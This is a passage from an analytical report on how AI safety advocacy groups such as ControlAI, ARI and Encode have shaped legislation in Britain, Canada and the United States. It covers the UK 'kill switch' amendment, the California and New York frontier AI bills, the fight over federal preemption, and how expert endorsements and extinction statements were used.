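The campaign's most concrete result in Britain so far is an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for computer networks behind essential services and extends them to data centres. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, tabled the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12). It would have allowed the government to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency, and the press soon called it a "kill switch".

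UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. At least two, John McDonnell (Labour) and Sir Desmond Swayne (Conservative), had signed ControlAI's statement. The independent, Iqbal Mohamed, had opened a debate on AI safety the previous December (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

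ControlAI contributed to the amendment's text, but it is not clear how much. The group says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it "was happy to work with" Sobel to propose the amendment, and elsewhere that it advised on it. According to lgonza, Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input.

NC12 would not have created the shutdown power directly. It would have let ministers create one through regulations. Before using it, the Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions held:

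- Something had compromised the security or operation of a network that the bill covers.
- An AI system running in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, whether or not a person was directing it.
- The result posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

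The regulations would have required data centre operators to prepare for a shutdown by installing the necessary equipment, providing secure communication channels and holding regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been an offence. After a shutdown, the operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

The amendment would also have required the minister to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown order and seek a debate in both houses. If officials had closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the measures or ordered compensation.

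Superintelligence appears only in the last part of the text, which would have required a government report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies. One of the causes to consider was the development of systems that can escape human oversight and compromise national security, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". ControlAI said that this could become the first definition of superintelligence in law. That overstates the clause, which mentions superintelligent AI as one example of a broader class and places no restriction on it.

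Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, also claimed in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* that the amendment would help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence on British soil. The amendment's text gives that claim little support, because an emergency had to involve an AI system already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. That would usually have excluded a dangerous model that a company was still testing in private.

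The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June 2026. Sobel argued that a single major AI-driven cyber incident could cost far more than the preparations, and two other Labour MPs, Melanie Ward and Luke Myer, backed the idea. But Sobel told the House, "I will not be pushing it to a vote", and asked the minister to consider adding NC12 to the bill, according to Hansard (2026), the official record.

The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the bill already gave the government a suitable power. If a threat to a regulated organisation's network endangers national security, the Secretary of State can direct that organisation to act, for instance to stop using an AI model and isolate the model. This answer covers much of the emergency power in NC12, but not the exercises, the shutdown equipment or the regular reports, which Narayan didn't discuss. He agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

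MPs did vote on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, by margins of 84 to 178 votes, according to figures in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Without government support, NC12 would very probably have lost too, so Sobel gave up little by settling for a meeting. The bill went to the House of Lords the next day without his clause, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026).

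Sobel didn't mention ControlAI's part when he spoke in the chamber. He opened by saying that his only declaration was a degree in information systems, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The next speaker, Graeme Downie, referred to his registered interest as parliamentary chair of the Campaign for Secure Technology and thanked it for preparing his two amendments and his speech. Sobel's link to ControlAI was already public, since he had promoted the amendment in the group's newsletter. But Downie told other MPs in a single sentence whose work they were hearing, and Sobel could easily have done the same.

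ControlAI has also written a complete bill, and its British website invites MPs to introduce it as a private member's bill, which is a bill from a legislator outside the government. Such bills rarely become law unless the government helps them get parliamentary time. Sobel has gone further than NC12 by proposing a ban on superintelligence.

### One employee in Canada

ControlAI has repeated the method in Canada with even fewer people. Samuel Buteau, who leads the work, briefed 34 legislators in February 2026. ControlAI reports that the group briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, which would be about a quarter of the Canadian Parliament.

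Buteau can speak about the risk as a specialist, an advantage García Martínez says she lacked. He is an AI researcher who worked with Bengio at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, so he doesn't have to rely entirely on a list of signatures for authority. He could also tell Canadians that dozens of British legislators had already signed. Like Miotti, he testified at the parliamentary hearings that ControlAI says resulted from its work.

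The Canadian figure doesn't show how many of the 120 came to agree with ControlAI. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 "members of Congress and staff", but according to lgonza, only 18 of the people it had met by May 2026 were members.

| | Britain | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2024 to February 2026 | Just over nine months | About nine months |
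| Briefings reported | 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians themselves | More than 120 MPs and senators | 18 members of Congress, and staff at more than 90 offices |
| People doing the work | About three advisers | One lead employee | Slightly more than one full-time post |
| Who reports it | García Martínez; staffing from lgonza | ControlAI; staffing from Miotti (2026) | lgonza |

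All the figures in the table come from ControlAI or people linked to it. The British and American columns differ partly because members of Congress have much larger offices than MPs, and congressional policy staff meet most of the lobbyists.

### Messages from constituents

ControlAI backs up its briefings with an email tool for constituents. Miotti reports that between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people used the group's tools to send over 160,000 messages to legislators in Britain and the United States. That is about five messages per person, and an American who writes once to both senators and a representative accounts for three. The message count is therefore a poor measure of how many voters care.

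Messages from constituents can help draw MPs to the briefings. An MP's staff spend much of their time on constituents, so a letter from a local voter is likely to get more attention than a pressure group's invitation. García Martínez says the issue became more prominent for MPs as more of their constituents used the tool.

But emails rarely produced a signature by themselves. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza estimates that these led directly to only five to ten of the 125 signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, whereas ControlAI says it took about two briefings. Since so few of the 160,000 messages came from British subscribers, the great majority probably went to members of Congress, and ControlAI had held far fewer meetings with those legislators themselves than with British ones.

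## How do the groups try to shape bills in Congress and the American states?

Members of Congress introduce thousands of bills in each two-year term and pass a small percentage of them, so winning over one legislator is not enough. A group also needs workable text, sponsors from both parties, a committee willing to vote, and allies who will defend the text when others try to weaken it. State legislatures have moved faster, and the groups won their first binding rules there. The groups have since spent much of their effort in Washington trying to keep Congress from overriding those rules.

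### From draft text to a committee vote

A group can hand a legislator a complete bill, as ControlAI does, or only a definition or a clause. Lawyers in Congress's Office of the Legislative Counsel then usually put the text into legal form. This can remove the outsider's wording, and no rule requires the sponsor to say where the idea came from. Groups can also seek changes to an existing draft. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of their Great American AI Act in June 2026, Obernolte invited experts and the public to comment before its formal introduction, Roll Call reported. The draft was 269 pages long, and a company with a large legal department can review that much text faster than a small non-profit can.

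Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so a group looks for a sponsor in each party. Events often help groups find these sponsors. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several new bipartisan efforts in the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks. Earlier that summer, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to make the government's AI testing office track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own. The bill is a direct response to a July statement signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides).

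Advocacy groups can't schedule such events, but they can get to know the legislators likely to act on them. In May 2024 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) held a forum on Capitol Hill with two Republican senators and the House Democrats Ted Lieu, Jim Himes and Don Beyer (Gastfriend (2024), *Bipartisan Lawmakers Discuss AI Policy at Americans for Responsible Innovation Forum*). All three House members joined the AI safety caucus that formed in November 2026. ARI may deserve little credit for that, since Beyer had already enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning.

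The bill then goes to a committee, which amends it and votes on it at a session called a markup. Committee staff negotiate much of the text beforehand, so groups lobby before the markup. In 2024 more than 45 organisations wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee just before it considered a bill to give the US AI Safety Institute a basis in law, according to the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. A chair can also delay a bill by not holding a markup. Stan reported that Ted Cruz cancelled an AI markup planned for before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

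Some groups hire lobbying firms for this stage. A firm sells contacts and knowledge of procedure, including which staffer is writing which section and how late an amendment can still be added. ARI's president is a former congressman and the CAIS Action Fund's executive director is a former chief of staff, so both groups already have some of that knowledge. Federal lobbying reports name the firms and their clients.

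Groups use coalition letters to show a committee that others support their position. Who signs depends heavily on what the letter asks for. In 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, led a letter in which more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities asked Congress to authorise the AI Safety Institute by the end of the year, according to ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. Technology companies could easily sign because the institute tested models by agreement and imposed no duties on anyone. Congress still did not pass the bill.

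Groups also have to watch for riders, which are provisions that legislators attach to a bill on another subject. Congress must pass some bills, such as the annual defence authorisation, so a rider on one of these bills can become law without its own vote. AI safety groups have mostly fought riders, but they don't object to the method itself. ARI supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the 2025 defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text.

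### SB 1047 and the veto of 2024

In California, a "sponsor" is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill, often after helping to write it. The legislator who introduces the bill is its "author". Committee analyses name the sponsors, so the public can see a group's connection to a bill, which usually stays private in Congress. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three sponsors. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* identifies them as the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security Action California, which is part of a group that works mainly on economic policy.

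The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

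Wiener gave ground in August 2024, partly in response to a letter from Anthropic:

- He dropped the Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have overseen developers.
- Developers would no longer have risked perjury charges over their safety statements.
- They would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, where the earlier text demanded "reasonable assurance" that they had prevented it.
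- The attorney general could no longer have sought penalties for careless safety practices before they caused harm or an imminent threat.

Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed it, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

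Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so his objection to size thresholds can't have been decisive. A more likely obstacle was that SB 1047 would have made developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their plans.

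### What the sponsors gave up to get SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, focused on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and in July he added transparency requirements in line with the report. Encode and Economic Security Action California, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project.

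The sponsors had given up the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The July text still required annual outside audits starting in 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after his veto.

New York's RAISE Act went through similar bargaining at a later stage. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes got it through the legislature in June 2025. That version banned unreasonably dangerous models and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed for a text much closer to SB 53. The compromise she signed in December dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, though it kept some terms stricter than California's.

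Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, has argued that each state win raises the standard for the next. The RAISE Act only partly supports this. Once California had settled for transparency requirements, companies and the governor could present SB 53 as the reasonable norm, and New York's stricter bill was weakened to bring it closer to SB 53. However, both House drafts of 2026 started from SB 53's duties and added outside audits, which Californian legislators had twice failed to enact.

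### The fight over a moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's large budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Putting the provision in a budget bill helped its supporters, because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. It also made the provision easier for members to miss. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, admitted after voting for the bill that she hadn't known about the provision and said she would have voted no.

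Budget bills may contain only provisions that affect the budget, so Senator Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, and so did 260 state legislators from all 50 states, split almost evenly between the parties. ARI helped to organise the legislators' letter, according to the article *Americans for Responsible Innovation* in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

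Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the decisive senator. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Child-safety advocates and others objected that the exemptions were too weak, because they did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The next day Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

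Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to delete it once it was certain to lose. The AI safety groups, which worry about human extinction, won mainly because others opposed the moratorium for more familiar reasons. Blackburn spoke of children and artists, and the governors defended the rights of states.

House Republicans tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption language to the annual defence bill, but the final bill left it out. Since then the administration has worked largely without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes what followed Trump's December executive order. In March 2026 the White House recommended a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal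 law would override state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

No court had settled that question when Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a weaker one based on notices to consumers. The Justice Department and xAI were suing over the old law at the time. A state may therefore retreat before a judge or Congress forces it to, although Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had doubts about the law from the time he signed it.

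In Congress the dispute moved to the wording of the Obernolte and Trahan bill. Just before the June draft was released, ARI began running advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts that urged her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the draft's preemption a "generational mistake". The bill that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July preempted less than the draft, and in November Trahan's office proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. The advertisements may have helped, but Democrats had also just won the House, which made it much easier for Trahan to ask for more. Her new proposal does not specify who would decide whether a state law is more protective, and the courts could spend years settling that question.

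### The letter of 16 September 2026

ARI and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders five days after Reuters reported the terms of a bill under negotiation there. Fewer than half of the 20 work mainly on the risks of advanced AI. The others include the consumer advocates Consumer Reports and Public Citizen; Common Sense Media and Design It For Us, which campaign for children's and young people's safety online; the conservative Institute for Family Studies; and the political reform groups Common Cause and Issue One.

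The signatories made three demands. The table sets them against the two main proposals in Congress at the time.

| Demand | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| The government, not companies, sets binding safety standards | Partly: companies write their own frameworks, and licensed auditors judge the largest developers' safety measures | Partly: a duty of care, with power to block some models |
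| Mandatory, independent evaluations of models | Yes, by auditors whom the companies hire | In dispute: Klobuchar wanted testing with government experts |
| States may go beyond the federal rules | No | No |

Preemption is probably the best explanation for why such different groups signed together. Child-safety and consumer organisations have their own state laws to protect, and a broad federal override could cancel those along with SB 53. They got little else from the text, which mentions safety rules for children's chatbots only near the end, as one of several further measures that deserve attention. In exchange for the promise of a federal floor, organisations with no history of work on AI catastrophe signed a text calling the risk "plausibly existential".

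AI safety groups gained allies whom senators already knew. Consumer Reports has tested products for decades, and the Institute for Family Studies can get the attention of Republican offices that might dismiss warnings about uncontrollable AI. The signatories also described AI as a consumer product and accused companies of endangering users, which makes sense to people who have no view on superintelligence.

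Several signatories had a direct stake in the state laws they were defending. The CAIS Action Fund and Encode had sponsored SB 1047, and a third signatory, Economic Security Project Action, had done so through a subsidiary. The Secure AI Project had sponsored SB 53, and Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, signed as an individual. Yet the groups were now asking Congress for more than they had obtained in either state, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both leave developers to write their own safety frameworks.

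A coalition this broad has to leave difficult details open. The signatories didn't say which models count as advanced, who should evaluate them, or whether a failed evaluation should stop a release. They asked Congress to preserve the states' right to add rules, but they also warned against trading strong state laws for "weaker federal standards", and a senator could read that as willingness to accept preemption in exchange for stronger federal standards.

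Timing limited what the letter could achieve. On the day the groups sent it, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had essentially lost its chance to act before the midterm elections. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told them that a broad AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the session that followed. He was instead seeking consent for a narrow bill to require a "kill switch" that companies would control. According to Solender, House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before its recess. Within two weeks, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar confirmed that the Senate talks had stalled.

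### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November 2026 Whitesides, Beyer and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group of legislators with a common interest. It can promote a bill but, unlike a committee, can't officially amend one or send it to the floor.

*Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three chairs. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers it notable that seven of the 26 are Republicans, because the White House opposes regulating AI. Including Moran, eight of the 29 members are Republicans.

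The caucus includes Obernolte, Trahan, the three people who wrote the proposed SAFE AI Act, and Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence. These members can agree more easily on incident reports than on a ban. At the launch, Whitesides rejected the choice between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. ControlAI will have trouble getting the caucus to adopt its main demand.

The caucus is more useful to other advocates. It plans to brief members and staff after serious AI incidents, connect congressional offices with outside experts, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute to legislation. An advocacy group with a respected specialist could reach many offices through one invitation. Companies could do the same, and the launch announcement lists AI developers first among those the caucus intends to convene.

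### AI specialists in congressional offices

Some non-profits pay for specialists to work temporarily in congressional offices. The best known in AI policy is the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It says it takes no policy positions, so this report does not count it as an advocacy group, but its early money came from a foundation that also funds AI safety work.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, described the programme in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy works. They then talk to possible hosts, which include congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. If both sides agree, Horizon pays for one or two years of full-time work. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year, far less than AI companies paid.

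Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its first class. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. According to that report, as relayed in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had such a fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

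Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules on present harms. They also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to leading AI companies and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The arrangement was legal, and Lazzaro pointed to a 1970 law that lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work temporarily in government.

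Zwetsloot replied that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy from the start. He said that fellows and their hosts choose what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes. He also said that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of the companies.

His answer deals with instructions from donors, but donors can have influence without giving instructions. By paying for specialists in AI and biotechnology rather than labour law, a donor affects which problems a small office can handle well. Horizon's donor base also remained narrow for a time. Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had spent only $2.66 million in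 its first year as an independent organisation.

The Washington Examiner also looked for effects on legislation and found at most suggestive evidence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was inserting its own staff into Congress. The GAIN AI Act is a poor example of industry influence, since the chipmaker Nvidia fought it. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and a source close to the institute said some fellows were sceptical of catastrophic AI risk.

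Three years after the first criticism, Horizon's programme is larger and well established. Open Philanthropy has renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Horizon took applications for its 2027 class until the end of August 2026 and says it has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Its pay now ranges from $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a job notice at Rutgers University. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists Horizon among many outside programmes, on subjects from geology to veterans' affairs. TechCongress, an older programme, also supplies technical staff and placed 15 technologists in House and Senate offices in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

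Congress could reduce its dependence on these donors by hiring more technical staff with its own money. Zwetsloot himself said in 2023 that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that government needed permanent in-house expertise.

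## What do endorsements and expert panels contribute?

Few legislators can judge for themselves whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, so they have to rely on people who seem to know. Advocacy groups collect endorsements (public signatures or statements of support) to show legislators. Their staff and allies also appear as experts before committees.

### What a signature is evidence of

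An AI researcher's endorsement of a claim about AI is some evidence that the claim is true, because researchers have relevant knowledge. The researcher's endorsement is much weaker evidence about policy, because someone who understands neural networks may not know whether China would keep to a treaty.

A legislator's endorsement is evidence of political support but adds almost nothing to the scientific case. ControlAI writes that it often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks of superintelligence but support its campaign by the end of the meeting. Those lawmakers are relying on the experts ControlAI has just told them about.

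Legislators can also sign the same text for different reasons. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, leads the London push for ControlAI's campaign. She told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Her list doesn't include ControlAI's main demand, a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

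In Canada, the size of the count depends heavily on one entry. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators backed the Canadian statement at its launch in June 2026. It names 15 individuals, plus Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois. The Bloc won 22 seats in the 2025 election, so its MPs probably made up more than half of the total. A party's official support is valuable to a campaign, but it doesn't show that each of its MPs has considered the question. By late November the count had passed 40, according to Samuel Buteau, ControlAI's lead in Canada, who posts as Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*

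An organisation's endorsement shows that its leaders will lend its name and perhaps some staff time. Consumer Reports' signature on the September letter to the Senate showed that a well-known consumer group wanted binding AI rules, but not that its product testers had assessed the risk of extinction.

### How the wording changed

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, says in the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026) that he initiated it. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, which made it easy for company heads and their critics to both sign it.

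Later campaigns were more specific about what governments should do.

| | Extinction statement | ControlAI, Britain | Statement on Superintelligence | ControlAI, Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2023 | From late 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| Organiser | Center for AI Safety | ControlAI | Future of Life Institute | ControlAI |
| Danger | Extinction from AI | Extinction from AI; superintelligence would compromise security | Not stated | "Extinction risk on par with nuclear war" |
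| Demand | Make the risk a global priority | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | Prohibition of superintelligence until two conditions hold | International prohibition of superintelligence |
| Cites earlier signatories | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by quoting the 2023 warning almost word for word and attributing it to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. (Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, won their Nobel Prizes in 2024, after signing.) ControlAI then adds its own claim that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ends by asking the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised. An MP who wants only audits and incident reports could sign the statement in good conscience.

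ControlAI's campaign home page says at the top that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent extinction, and further down that over 125 British lawmakers support its campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI". A reader could easily conclude that all of them want a ban. A better measure of British support for a ban is the request that more than 70 parliamentarians made to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in September 2026.

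The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* departs further from the original. In it, ControlAI writes that the experts and company heads "have warned that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The 2023 signatories listed both risks as priorities but did not say they were equally large. ControlAI also applies the warning to superintelligence, which the 2023 sentence doesn't mention, and asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it.

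The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the warning in 2023, but their companies have kept trying to build more capable systems. ControlAI can fairly cite them in support of the warning, but not of the remedy it proposes. It has a stronger case for citing Hinton, Krueger and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who have endorsed the Canadian campaign directly. ControlAI has since reused the Canadian text for a campaign in Germany, and its page for that campaign still says that "Canada should negotiate" the agreement.

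Other advocates have also paraphrased the 2023 sentence as a stronger claim. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Canadian MPs that researchers and company heads had signed a statement that AI "presents an extinction risk to humanity". *Sign our open statement*, ControlAI's petition for the public, says the experts have warned that AI "threatens human extinction". These paraphrases present a view about priorities as a finding about danger, though they have some basis, since people who want to reduce a risk presumably think it exists.

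FLI's October 2025 statement proposed prohibiting superintelligence until scientists widely agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the statement as building on earlier open letters, including the centre's own, and reports more than 50,000 signatories.

Even prominent signatories described the superintelligence statement differently. In FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's president Max Tegmark says that experts want to ban superintelligence. In the same release, Russell calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement allows both readings because it doesn't specify who would decide that scientists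 had reached a consensus.

Tegmark also claimed that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure seems to come from an FLI poll in which 5 per cent supported current unregulated development. If so, the 95 per cent includes undecided people. In the same poll, 64 per cent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

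### Does a long list of experts make the claim credible?

The argument from authority is that AI scientists know more about AI than legislators do, and many of these scientists have signed a warning about extinction, so legislators should take the warning seriously. Whether this argument works depends on how the signatures came about.

The list of signatories doesn't show what share of the field agrees with them, because researchers who considered the risk negligible had nothing to sign. Surveys can help. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Between 38 and 51 per cent, again depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per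 cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Concern is therefore common among AI researchers, including many who never signed anything. Most respondents also thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, which campaigners mention less often.

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part in the survey. AI Impacts tried to reduce bias by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions in advance, but worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply. Small changes to the questions also changed the answers. Krueger has named Grace among the researchers who share his concerns.

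Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, rejects all numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI. In The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026), he calls a 10 per cent estimate a "gut vibe check" that people present as a measurement. He is right that nobody can calculate this probability from past cases. But governments still have to act on expert judgement about unprecedented events, and a company that sells AI models has reasons to play down the danger.

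The 2023 sentence is worded vaguely enough that a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it, and so could one who expects extinction. The signatures therefore support the claim that the risk deserves serious work, but not the claim that extinction is likely.

A thousand signatures are also weaker evidence if the signatories rely on the same few arguments and on each other's names. Some of this overlap among advocates was visible at the Canadian hearings, where witnesses from different organisations explained in nearly the same words that developers "grow" AI systems rather than write them line by line. In February 2026 Tegmark complained that Canada regulates sandwiches more than AI, and in April Connor Leahy of ControlAI made the same complaint to senators. The point about how developers train AI is correct, but hearing it from four witnesses adds little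 to hearing it from one.

Critics also question the signatories' interests. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said in September 2026 that calls to slow AI down serve American AI companies. Gomez had a similar worry when he criticised a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. He feared that a few companies would set the rules and shut out competitors.

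Krueger told MPs that it was "demonstrably false" to call the extinction warning a corporate publicity stunt, because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He said that for most of his time in the field, researchers feared that raising the subject would hurt their careers. This is a good defense of academics who had something to lose by signing, but a weaker one of company heads, who might gain from rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

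Academics can have interests too. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for safe AI development by Yoshua Bengio and his non-profit LawZero. Bengio had signed the statement three years earlier, so the money can't explain his signature. But he now leads an organisation that benefits when governments worry about unsafe AI, and legislators should weigh that as they would a company's interest.

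A modest form of the argument from authority holds despite these objections. Legislators have good reason to hold hearings and require testing if many informed people without an obvious motive consider a catastrophe possible, even if most experts don't expect one, because nobody could undo an extinction. To justify a worldwide prohibition, advocates also have to show that countries could enforce it and that it would be worth the benefits lost. The signatures don't help much with either.

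### The Canadian hearings

Unlike a list of names, a hearing lets legislators ask experts for their reasons. On 17 September 2025 the ethics committee of the Canadian House of Commons agreed to a proposal by Luc Thériault, a Bloc Québécois MP, to study the challenges of AI and how to regulate it. According to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), he told witnesses that the "Statement on Superintelligence" had prompted him, but he then paraphrased the 2023 sentence. FLI's statement can't have prompted him, because FLI launched it five weeks after the committee's decision (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

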